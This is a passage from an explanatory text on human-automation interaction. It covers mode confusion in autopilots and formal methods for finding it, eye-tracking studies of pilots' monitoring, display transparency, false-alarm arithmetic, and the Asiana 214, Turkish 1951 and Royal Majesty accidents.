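Pilots may forget what they know about an automated system if they rarely use that knowledge. In *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, Javaux (2002) explains gaps in users' knowledge by implicit learning, or learning from practice without trying to. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review his method, among others, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Javaux starts with everything an operator needs to know about the machine, works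 out how often the operator has to use each piece of knowledge, and assumes that the rarely used pieces fade. For an autopilot, the knowledge that remained was enough for ordinary flying but could lead to mode confusion in rare conditions.

Pilots may well forget the MD-88 rule. Suppose a pilot levels off ten times a week and changes the climb during one in 500 of those manoeuvres. The exception then matters about once a year. All the other manoeuvres fit the simple rule that an armed capture stops the climb. A pilot who learned the exception in training and passed a test on it may still be relying on the simple rule a year later. Bainbridge had made a similar point about plant operators.

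Javaux's account lets an analyst predict a mental model without questioning any pilots. Rushby suggested taking the model that a training course is meant to teach, removing the rules that pilots will use too rarely to remember, and repeating the search with the simplified model. If that model produces a dangerous mismatch, the designer has a reason to change the system's rule, since adding a sentence to the manual is a poor remedy.

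### Error states and blocking states

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method for finding particular kinds of disagreement. The analyst sorts the machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart, such as safe and unsafe. The analyst then combines the machine with the user's model, so that each combined state pairs what the machine is doing with what the user believes. An error state is a pair in which the user takes an unsafe state for a safe one, or the reverse. The last row of the MD-88 table is an error state. In a blocking state, the machine can do something that is impossible under the user's model. Bredereke and Lankenau also mention augmenting states, in which the user expects a change that the machine will not make.

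An invented industrial mixer with five states shows how the method works.

| State of the mixer | Safe to open the lid? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Yes | The start button begins slow mixing |
| Slow mixing | No | After a minute, fast mixing begins; the stop button cuts the motor and the blades coast |
| Fast mixing | No | The stop button cuts the motor and the blades coast |
| Coasting | No | The blades come to rest |
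| Resting | Yes | A second press of the stop button makes the mixer idle; otherwise slow mixing resumes after five minutes so that the batch does not set |

The operator's model has two states, running and stopped, and the buttons switch between them. Two presses are enough to reach an error state: the operator starts the mixer, then stops it, and believes the lid is safe to open, but the blades are still turning. Once the blades come to rest, the belief is correct again, but only for five minutes, because the mixer can then start by itself. The operator's model has no such transition, so the pair of "resting" and "stopped" is a blocking state. If the mixer starts while the operator has a hand inside, the operator could be badly hurt.

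A repaired model needs only four states: idle, running, coasting and resting. Slow and fast mixing can both count as running for the operator, because both are unsafe and the stop button does the same thing in each. Coasting has to stay separate from running, or the operator might wait for the blades to stop without having pressed the button. Resting has to stay separate from idle because only a resting mixer restarts by itself. The operator can follow this model only if the mixer shows when its blades have stopped, for example with a lamp.

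Heymann and Degani turned this kind of merging into an algorithm. As Bolton and colleagues describe it, the algorithm combines states within a class wherever this creates no inconsistency, and the reduced model shows what information the display has to provide. The algorithm is also useful to whoever writes the manual, because it separates the details an operator must know from those that are safe to leave out.

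The same kinds of disagreement occur outside cockpits and factories. Bredereke found one in a telephone system with call waiting. Users learn that they can put any caller on hold, but some systems make an exception for emergency numbers. Someone who puts a sick friend on hold to call for help then can't put the emergency operator on hold to pass instructions to the friend.

### Design features that invite mode confusion

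Writing a user model takes time, and a designer may want to know first where to look. In 1997 Leveson and her colleagues identified six features of automated systems that can lead to mode confusion, drawing on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, tried the list on a descent computer based loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner, with many details made up. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, searched for most of the features in the rules of a flight guidance system, which works out the steering commands for an autopilot. The six features are:

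- Ambiguous interfaces, in which the same entry or display can mean different things. The window at Strasbourg that showed both vertical speed and descent angle is an example.
- Inconsistent behaviour, in which similar situations call for different responses. In the descent computer that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, a message to add drag requires the pilot to use the speed brakes, while a message to reduce drag requires nothing, because the computer will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.
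- Indirect mode changes. If the aircraft is still too fast as it nears an altitude where a speed limit applies, the same computer stops the descent by itself and resumes it once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears, but the mode display does not change.
- Lack of appropriate feedback. José Campos and Michael Harrison modelled a pump that feeds medicine into a patient's vein and found that pressing a function key could replace the message showing that medicine was flowing, while it continued to flow.
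- Limits on the operator's authority, which can keep a pilot from making a manoeuvre that an emergency requires. A related problem is a command that the machine ignores without any sign, as in Rushby's last repair of the MD-88 rules.
- Unintended side effects, in which an action has a second result that the operator did not expect. In the flight guidance system, the switch for the flight director's guidance bars can also turn the mode display on or off.

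Some of these features are inherent in automation. Joshi and colleagues point out that removing every indirect mode change would mean losing the benefits of delegating work to a machine. A match with the list is therefore a reason to look more closely, and engineers and pilots still have to judge whether it matters.

Joshi and colleagues used their tools in an unusual way to find such matches. They stated something they expected to be false, then used the failed proof to learn why it was false. A committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists had identified "roll" mode as one that might confuse pilots, because in this system no pilot selects it directly. It turns on when another mode turns off. The team knew of 19 ways to enter roll mode, but first had to correct several of them because a pilot who pressed two switches at once could end up in a different mode. They then tried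 to prove that there were no others. The proof failed, and the final list had 21 entries. Neither addition was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to produce the full list without the tools.

The same analysis exposed a hidden mode, meaning a difference in behaviour that the pilot cannot see. The effect of the flight director switch on the mode display depends partly on whether the copilot's flight director is on, which the pilot can check only by looking across at the copilot's screen. Joshi and colleagues thought this would probably confuse few pilots.

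Unlike the comparison of models, the list needs no assumptions about what pilots believe, and Leveson and Palmer used it to find the original MD-88 fault by hand. They missed the fault in their own repair, which Rushby found by comparing the new rules with a pilot's expectations. Rodriguez and colleagues, who included Leveson, wrote that the MD-88 study had shown that a description of the software alone was not enough to identify such errors, and they added a simple user model to their own method.

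### What a search can miss

Each additional on-off setting doubles the number of possible states, so 30 settings give more than a billion combinations. This rapid growth is called the state explosion problem, and numerical quantities make it worse. If Rushby had recorded both the aircraft's altitude and the selected altitude to the nearest foot, up to 40,000 feet, his seven states would have become about 11 billion. He needed only two events, getting near the selected altitude and reaching it, because the exact height made no difference to the modes.

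Much of the skill in model checking is in finding simplifications like this one. Tools can often search tens of millions of states one by one, and far more by treating large groups of states together. Continuous quantities were still difficult when Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, which put the limit at about half a dozen for methods designed to handle them. By then, Rushby and others had used such methods to reproduce a known problem in the speed protection of an early version of the A320.

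Simplifying also removes information. In Rushby's model, events have an order but no duration, so turning the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode change is the same as turning it ten seconds after. The search shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often a pilot would act in that short interval or whether anybody could react in time. An engineer would want to know both when deciding whether to pay for a repair.

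A more basic objection is that the analyst makes up the mental model. Donald Norman, who studied how people understand everyday devices, described real mental models as incomplete, unstable and without firm boundaries, which makes them hard to write down as a tidy set of states. Bredereke and Lankenau agree that extracting one from an individual is difficult and expensive. They argue that even an imperfect model is useful, because a confusion that affects one plausible user may well affect another. Rushby likewise wanted to find bad designs, not to explain how people think. This defence works when the search finds a problem, but a search that finds none covers only the users the analyst imagined.

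Rushby acknowledged that his method does not deal with surprises that occur when people have the right mental model but fail to recall it, or have too much to attend to. If the Strasbourg captain knew his mode and dialled the wrong number from habit, comparing his beliefs with the machine's modes would have found no mismatch. Leveson's list would have been more useful in that case, because it directs attention to the ambiguous window whatever the captain believed.

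Some false alarms come from physically impossible sequences. Rushby's rules, for example, allow an aircraft to arrive at its altitude and only afterwards get near it. He left such sequences in deliberately, because if the system never breaks the requirement with them included, it cannot break it with them removed. An analyst who gets an absurd result can add the missing restriction. Other false alarms involve events that are possible but harmless, as with the flight director switch. Joshi and colleagues found that one underlying condition could produce several counterexamples, and that it often took an expert to work out what they had in common.

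A search that finds no fault proves only that every reachable state of the model meets the requirement being checked, provided that the tool works correctly. The proof does not cover a requirement that nobody thought to write, a user with different expectations, or a difference between the model and the finished machine. Rushby described his aim as finding potential surprises, not proving that there were none. The result is still stronger evidence than a series of simulator flights without faults, because the search covers every sequence within the model's limits.

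### Use in industry

Industry took part in this research early. Steven Miller, one of the three researchers who searched the flight guidance rules, worked for Rockwell Collins, a manufacturer of cockpit electronics. But the three analysed a specification written to be representative of flight guidance systems, and they said the results still had to be taken back to a product's engineers and pilots.

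Bolton and colleagues list applications to medical pumps, an electric wheelchair and the air-conditioning panel of a Toyota Corolla. They also report that interface designers do not normally write formal models, so someone has to create one for the search. Stating the requirements is laborious too. To show that users of a syringe pump could get from any of its 54 screen states to any other, Campos and Harrison had to generate a separate requirement for each pair, or 2,862 counting each direction separately. All the requirements held. Researchers have tried to reduce this effort with tools that generate the requirements automatically, translate ordinary interface code into a formal model, or let designers enter rules in a table without programming.

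The search takes considerably less work if the documents already exist. Rodriguez and colleagues built their user model from the kind of information found in a pilot's guide, compared it with the software specification, and found that the two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. A company that has both a manual and a specification can make this comparison without interviewing pilots, and every disagreement is an error in one document or the other.

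Leveson's group has since extended its work beyond the rules. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapted a hazard analysis that considers software, people and organisations together. This kind of analysis can include causes that a table of modes leaves out, such as an organisation's safety culture. Model checking needs explicit rules to search, and systems that learn their behaviour from data have no table of rules for an analyst to read.

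## Showing what the machine is doing and what it will do next

Searching the rules cannot remove every surprise, so the displays have to show supervisors which rules are in force and what the machine will do next. Early surveys suggested that cockpit displays did this poorly. In 1986 and 1987 the human factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they still didn't understand.

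### What surprised pilots of the Boeing 737

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, set out to identify those surprises. They focused on the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a planned route. Pilots can type a whole flight plan on a keyboard between the seats, or turn knobs on a panel below the windscreen to set a single target such as a heading or an altitude.

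Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. That is too few to establish how common the problems were, but the pilots described them in detail. Vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer plans and flies the climb or descent, caused the most trouble. In 38 reports, pilots described difficulty with its logic and calculations, often because they could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

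In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time they found the cause and started down, the aircraft was so far above its path that the computer made it descend at 6,000 feet per minute, and its speed rose to the maximum allowed.

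Sarter also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. They soon mastered routine operations, but even in the last sessions many could not explain why the system behaved as it did in unfamiliar situations.

The researchers then built the reported problems into an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft in service, and six were about to finish training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder:

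- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** At that speed, pulling the throttles back is not enough, because the automatic throttle will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described the procedure.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** The pilots had to say what they would do if air traffic control ordered a turn late in the approach. Three knew all three methods and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked, such as pressing the approach button again.
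- **Predicting the display.** Only five pilots could name both of the main automatic throttle indications that appear during take-off.
- **Noticing a lost signal.** The observer cut off the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. The main display showed the loss only by removing a pointer and the guidance bars. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display.

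After the flight, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work around gaps in their knowledge for years by using a few familiar modes, so a survey that asks them what they don't understand will probably miss some of those gaps. But some of the experiment's questions tested what pilots could explain in a trainer, which may differ from what they would do in an aircraft.

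The two researchers then studied the more highly automated Airbus A320, first collecting reports of surprises from its pilots and then observing pilots in full-mission simulations. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The newer design also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. This may be because the A320's systems did more on their own and affected one another more.

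### Where 747 pilots looked

These studies left open whether pilots had failed to look at the mode display or had looked without understanding it. Sarter, Wickens and Randall Mumaw of Boeing therefore tracked pilots' eyes in an experiment published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the setup. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They had to handle late changes to the runway, speed and altitude, several of which took the aircraft out of the mode they wanted.

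The 747 shows its current modes as short text labels on each pilot's main flight display. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes an experiment in which, three times during each flight, experimenters replaced a label with one that was wrong for that phase of the flight and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false label, ten at the second and ten at the third. A pilot called out the error in only one of those 31 cases.

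The pilots often missed genuine changes too. The display draws a green box around a new label for ten seconds, but pilots did not look at the label within 20 seconds for 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of automatic changes they could expect, and 40% of automatic changes that were harder to anticipate. The first two figures are close, which suggests that pilots checked their own selections no more reliably than the automatic changes they could expect.

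The clearest example of looking without understanding came at the end of the cruise. The experimenters had arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT, a mode in which it would hold its altitude after passing the planned start of the descent. It had to be in VNAV PTH to descend automatically, and only four of the 20 pilots made sure that it was. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise and did nothing. The remaining seven either did not look or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman add in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it hadn't.

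A second simulator experiment produced similar results with complete crews. Björklund and colleagues had six crews fly a newer model of the 737 from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots exchanging roles. Company policy was to look at each new mode label, verify it and call it out. The modes changed 521 times, but the pilots made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of these they spoke before looking at the label. A pilot who does this may be announcing the mode they asked for without checking that the machine entered it. Of the 418 changes with eye-tracking data, pilots had not looked at 40% after 20 seconds, as in the 747 study.

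Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking at it directly, and can look at a label while thinking about something else. Eye tracking alone therefore could not have explained the missed descents. Observing what the pilots did, and testing their knowledge of the modes after the flight, helped show whether a pilot had missed a label or misunderstood it.

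### Why a mode label is weak feedback

The 747 pilots had the letters VNAV ALT in front of them throughout the last part of the cruise, so the data were available. Woods and Sarter distinguish availability from observability, which is how easily a supervisor can extract the meaning of the data shown. They give mode labels as an example of very low observability. They judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

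A mode change alters only a few letters on a busy screen, and most of the time pilots have no reason to look at them. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." During automatic approaches, the 747 pilots spent on average 2% of their time looking at the mode labels, compared with 14% on the aircraft's attitude, 9% on its speed and 7% on its altitude. A small share is reasonable for something that changes rarely, but it means a pilot must either know when to look or happen to look at the right moment.

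A pilot who reads a mode's label must recall what the mode does. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a paper by Boeing researchers, who counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the flight plan, when some modes take it from the panel. To predict what the aircraft will do, a pilot may therefore have to combine the label with a number on the panel and another on a page of the flight computer that isn't open.

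Woods and Sarter doubted that telling pilots to look harder, or to call out each change, would help much. Evidence from Björklund's crews, who had such a rule, supports this doubt. Woods and Sarter also expected little from minor changes to the labels.

### Three requirements for a better display

Woods and Sarter proposed that new displays should draw attention to changes as well as show the current setting. They also proposed that displays should show what should happen next and when. Pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance from the overall pattern, they proposed, without reading each item and working out how it fits with the others.

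Their example of success was the moving map, which draws the planned route as a line and shows the aircraft's position on it. A pilot who looks at the map can see the next turn coming and can see at once if the aircraft is leaving the route, without having to know the name of the steering mode.

Vertical navigation is harder to draw. Woods and Sarter describe it as a four-dimensional problem because it involves both the aircraft's position in space and the timing of its movements. Whether an aircraft can reach a given altitude by a given point depends on the distance left, its speed and the wind. Speeding up can steepen the descent, but the pilot may then have too little distance left to slow down. Some newer cockpits have a vertical situation display, which shows the planned path from the side.

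Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about how they manage difficult descents, mostly without such a display. In one case, air traffic control keeps an aircraft at 31,000 feet beyond its planned descent point, though it must cross a later point at or below 16,000 feet. The pilots would work out in their heads what the display doesn't show, using a rule of thumb that each thousand feet of descent takes about three nautical miles. Losing 15,000 feet takes about 45 miles, so they know how long they can wait before telling the controller that they cannot comply.

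They also rely on a green arc that some Boeing aircraft draw on the map to show where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude. If the arc lies beyond the point where an altitude limit applies, the aircraft is descending too slowly. The arc meets the requirements to show the future and allow a check at a glance, but it extrapolates from the aircraft's present motion. In the MD-88 case, where the autopilot had dropped its altitude limit, such an arc could have shown where the aircraft would reach 5,000 feet, but not that it would keep climbing. To warn the pilot, the prediction would also have had to include the autopilot's rules.

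### Norman's argument about feedback

In his 1990 article *The "Problem" with Automation*, Donald Norman argued that the fault lay in inappropriate feedback and interaction, not in too much automation. He asked readers to imagine a captain handing the controls either to an autopilot or to a first officer. From the captain's point of view, the task is equally automated in both cases, because someone or something else is doing it. If the aircraft began to pull to one side, however, the first officer would probably remark on how much correction it needed. An autopilot would make the same correction silently, and the captain might not learn of the problem until the autopilot had nearly reached its limits.

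Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward middle stage. It could take over work people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less or more capable.

The 747 results support Norman's emphasis on feedback. Nine pilots looked at a correct label and still did not know, or did not realise, that the aircraft would fail to descend. Better feedback would have had to show them that consequence. It would not solve every problem Bainbridge described, because a perfectly informed pilot can still be out of practice at flying by hand. The dispute between Norman and people who blame over-automation is therefore partly about which problem matters most. Norman has the stronger case where a supervisor has the skill and authority to correct the machine but does not know that it needs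 correcting. This was largely the situation in a 2013 accident in San Francisco.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no fault in the aircraft that explained the crash. Its 2014 report describes an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat.

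The radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. They let the aircraft get too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the automation added power and started a climb.

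The trainee switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, moving the levers by hand puts the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves them where the pilot put them and no longer controls speed. The 777 could also reactivate the automatic throttle if the aircraft became too slow, but this protection did not work in HOLD.

A mode label on the main flight display changed to HOLD, but none of the pilots noticed. The trainee believed that the automatic throttle would keep the speed from falling too low, as it would have in most of the situations he had encountered.

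The crew had one more chance to restore speed control without knowing that they had lost it. Turning off both pilots' flight directors at the same time would have returned the automatic throttle to holding the selected speed, but they turned off only the trainee's.

The engines remained at or near idle for more than a minute. At first the crew needed low thrust because they were too high. The aircraft then sank below the correct path, and the trainee raised the nose, which slowed it further. Its speed fell to about 103 knots, well below the target of 137. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet and began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid the wall. A low-speed warning had sounded only about 11 seconds before impact.

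The Board found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, Boeing's inadequate description of them, shortcomings in Asiana's training, poor communication between the pilots, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

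Asiana accepted that its crew had made mistakes but argued that the automatic throttle's logic had misled them. Boeing maintained that the aircraft had worked as designed. Both claims fit the facts. The crew should have seen the airspeed falling, whether or not they understood HOLD. But a Federal Aviation Administration test pilot had raised a concern about the same feature during the certification of the Boeing 787, so the trainee was not the only pilot to find it unexpected.

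The label was weak by Woods and Sarter's requirements. It named the new mode but didn't show that, as a result, nothing was controlling the speed. Someone who expects the machine to hold a speed could even take the word "hold" to mean that it was doing so. A display that showed where the speed would be in ten seconds, or marked the speed target as inactive, would have made the problem easier to see.

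### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Four years earlier, the automatic throttle of another airliner had also stopped maintaining speed, for a different reason. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board found that a faulty radio altimeter had given a height of minus eight feet when the aircraft was nearly 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle followed its rule for landing and reduced the engines to idle, which is sensible just above the runway.

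The display showed the label RETARD. The aircraft had joined the approach path from above and needed to slow down, so low engine power looked normal at first. The autopilot, which was using the other altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the path as the speed dropped.

At San Francisco, the automatic throttle had correct information but followed a rule that the crew did not expect. The crew at Amsterdam would have accepted the throttle's landing rule, but the throttle was using false information about height. Understanding the rule would not have been enough, because the pilots also needed to know which height the throttle was using. Showing a mode's inputs next to its name would help with such failures, but it would also give pilots more to read.

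### Displays that reveal reasoning and plans

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided this information into three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The first covers the machine's goals and current actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and how uncertain they are.

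Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested these levels in 2016. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles using a program that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The program's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the program lacked information that the participant had. People made better choices when the display included the program's reasoning, and better still when it also included predictions and uncertainty. They took no longer to respond, and their workload was no higher by their own ratings or by objective measures.

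More information does not always help. Julia Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a convoy with advice from a route-planning program. People were less likely to accept bad advice when they could see the program's reasoning, but much of this benefit disappeared when the researchers also showed them an ambiguous detail.

In a 2022 review, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it. Results varied with the task, the kind of machine and how well the designers had fitted the new information into existing displays.

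These findings apply only partly to autopilots. Someone who has to accept or reject a plan has a reason to read the explanation and usually has time to, but a pilot whose autopilot changes mode during a descent may be talking to air traffic control and have no reason to look at the mode display. The 747 pilots often failed to look at a new label within 20 seconds, so pilots would probably miss an explanation in the same place just as often. This is a reason to put the information where pilots already look, for example by marking the airspeed indicator when the automatic throttle stops controlling speed.

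## Designing alarms for rare failures

Even a well-placed display helps only if somebody looks at it, so rare faults need an alarm, usually a sound, to draw the supervisor's attention. Bainbridge saw two difficulties with this. It is hard to notice when an alarm has failed, and a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is out of control.

### Faults that stay hidden

A silent alarm may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but the second alarm can break as well. Engineers can reduce the problem by running a constant current through the alarm circuit and making the alarm sound when the current stops, so that a cut wire triggers the alarm instead of disabling it. This doesn't help when a sensor sticks at a normal reading, so staff also have to test alarms regularly. If they test once a month, an alarm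 that fails at a random moment goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. Some alarms never work, such as a sensor alert on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank at 80 degrees by adjusting a steam valve that is normally 40% open. Scale builds up on the heating pipes, and the controller has to open the valve by another two percentage points every hour to hold the temperature. For 30 hours the thermometer reads 80 degrees. Then the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to fall. A temperature alarm would sound only after that, but an alarm that sounded when the valve passed 60% would give the operator 20 hours' notice.

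Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic controllers to check for unusual movements of this kind. Her rule that "automatic systems should fail obviously" applies to the tank because its controller works well enough to hide the problem.

### Why most alarms can be false

The valve alarm might also sound on a cold morning, when the tank needs more steam and nothing is wrong. When faults are rare, such false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and the alarm sounds in 99% of checks with a fault and 1% of checks without one. A million checks then include 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms, so just under 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real.

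In general, let p be the share of checks with a fault, h the share of faults that the alarm catches, and f the share of normal checks in which it sounds. The proportion of alarms that are real is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. In the example, raising h from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm per million checks, while halving f would remove about 5,000 false ones. If the machine makes one check a minute, the operator hears a false alarm about every 100 minutes and a real one about once a week. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

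A designer can trade false alarms for missed faults, or the reverse, by moving the alarm's threshold. Suppose the alarm depends on a temperature. Normal readings follow a bell curve around 100 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault shifts the whole curve so that it centers on 146.5 degrees. A threshold of 123.3 degrees gives roughly the error rates used above.

| Alarm threshold | Faults missed, out of 100 | False alarms per million checks | Alarms that are real |
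|---|---|---|---|
| 120 degrees | 0.4 | 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 123.3 degrees | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 130 degrees | 5 | 1,350 | 7% |
| 140 degrees | 26 | 32 | 70% |

Designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer a low threshold, because a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. Requiring two sensors to detect a fault before the alarm sounds can reduce false alarms while still catching most faults. If each sensor has the original error rates and their errors are independent, the alarm will catch 98% of faults and give about 100 false alarms per million checks, so about half of its alarms will be real. If the sensors tend to make the same errors at the same time, much of this gain disappears.

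### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often an alarm means a fault, and reliance on how often silence means there is none. These two rates can be very different. In the original example, 99% of alarms are false, but there is a fault in only one of the 989,902 checks where the alarm stays silent. An operator guided by these odds alone would doubt nearly every alarm and see no reason to check the plant while the alarm was silent.

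In two experiments, participants steered a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with the help of an alarm. False alarms made people worse at dealing with system failures. Missed failures made them worse at their other tasks, probably because they spent more time checking the systems themselves. Compliance and reliance seemed largely separate in these experiments, but less so in later ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. In another experiment, with alarms that were 55% to 100% reliable, each kind of error reduced both responses, though false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance.

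These results suggest that false alarms make people less willing to act on real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This weakens the case for a low threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an automatic alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Suppose operators responded to half of the alarms at the 123.3-degree threshold but to nine in ten at 130 degrees. They would deal with about 50 of every 100 faults at the lower threshold and 86 at the higher one, even though the alarm itself would miss more faults at the higher threshold.

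The cause of a false alarm may matter as well. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished random activations, which a driver cannot interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the system classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. Unnecessary alarms may help a driver learn what the system responds to, but random ones cannot.

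### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The autopilot kept it on a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched, as it was designed to, to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. The autopilot could then no longer correct for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

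The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps, then continuously displayed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch could not easily see or hear it. The receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant and copied positions from the receiver onto a chart every hour, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

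The autopilot continuously compared its dead-reckoning position with the receiver's position and sounded its own loud alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both relied on the same compass and speed instruments and calculated almost the same position. The check was no longer independent, so the alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted about 17 miles off its track.

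The receiver did mark its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or stop updating them. Both devices worked as programmed, but the industry's data standard gave the two companies no agreed way to indicate that a receiver without satellite data was using dead reckoning.

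Earlier interruptions of the satellite signal had generally lasted a few minutes and usually set off the loud alarm. The NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of the letters on the receiver. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this habit in 1980 as primary/backup inversion, in which people treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

A depth alarm could also have alerted the crew. They normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting they used in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. Set to three metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The crew had other clues too. The second officer did not see an expected buoy but told the captain that he had. He also took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and, later, blue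 and white water ahead.

At 22:25 on 10 June, the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB wrote that the crew had failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, although the times in its report give about 33 and a half.

The Board blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. It recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them. It also wanted navigation systems to compare independent receivers. The ship had a second receiver, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the shoal, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time. The Board concluded that an alarm comparing the two might have prevented the grounding.

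### The Milford Haven explosion

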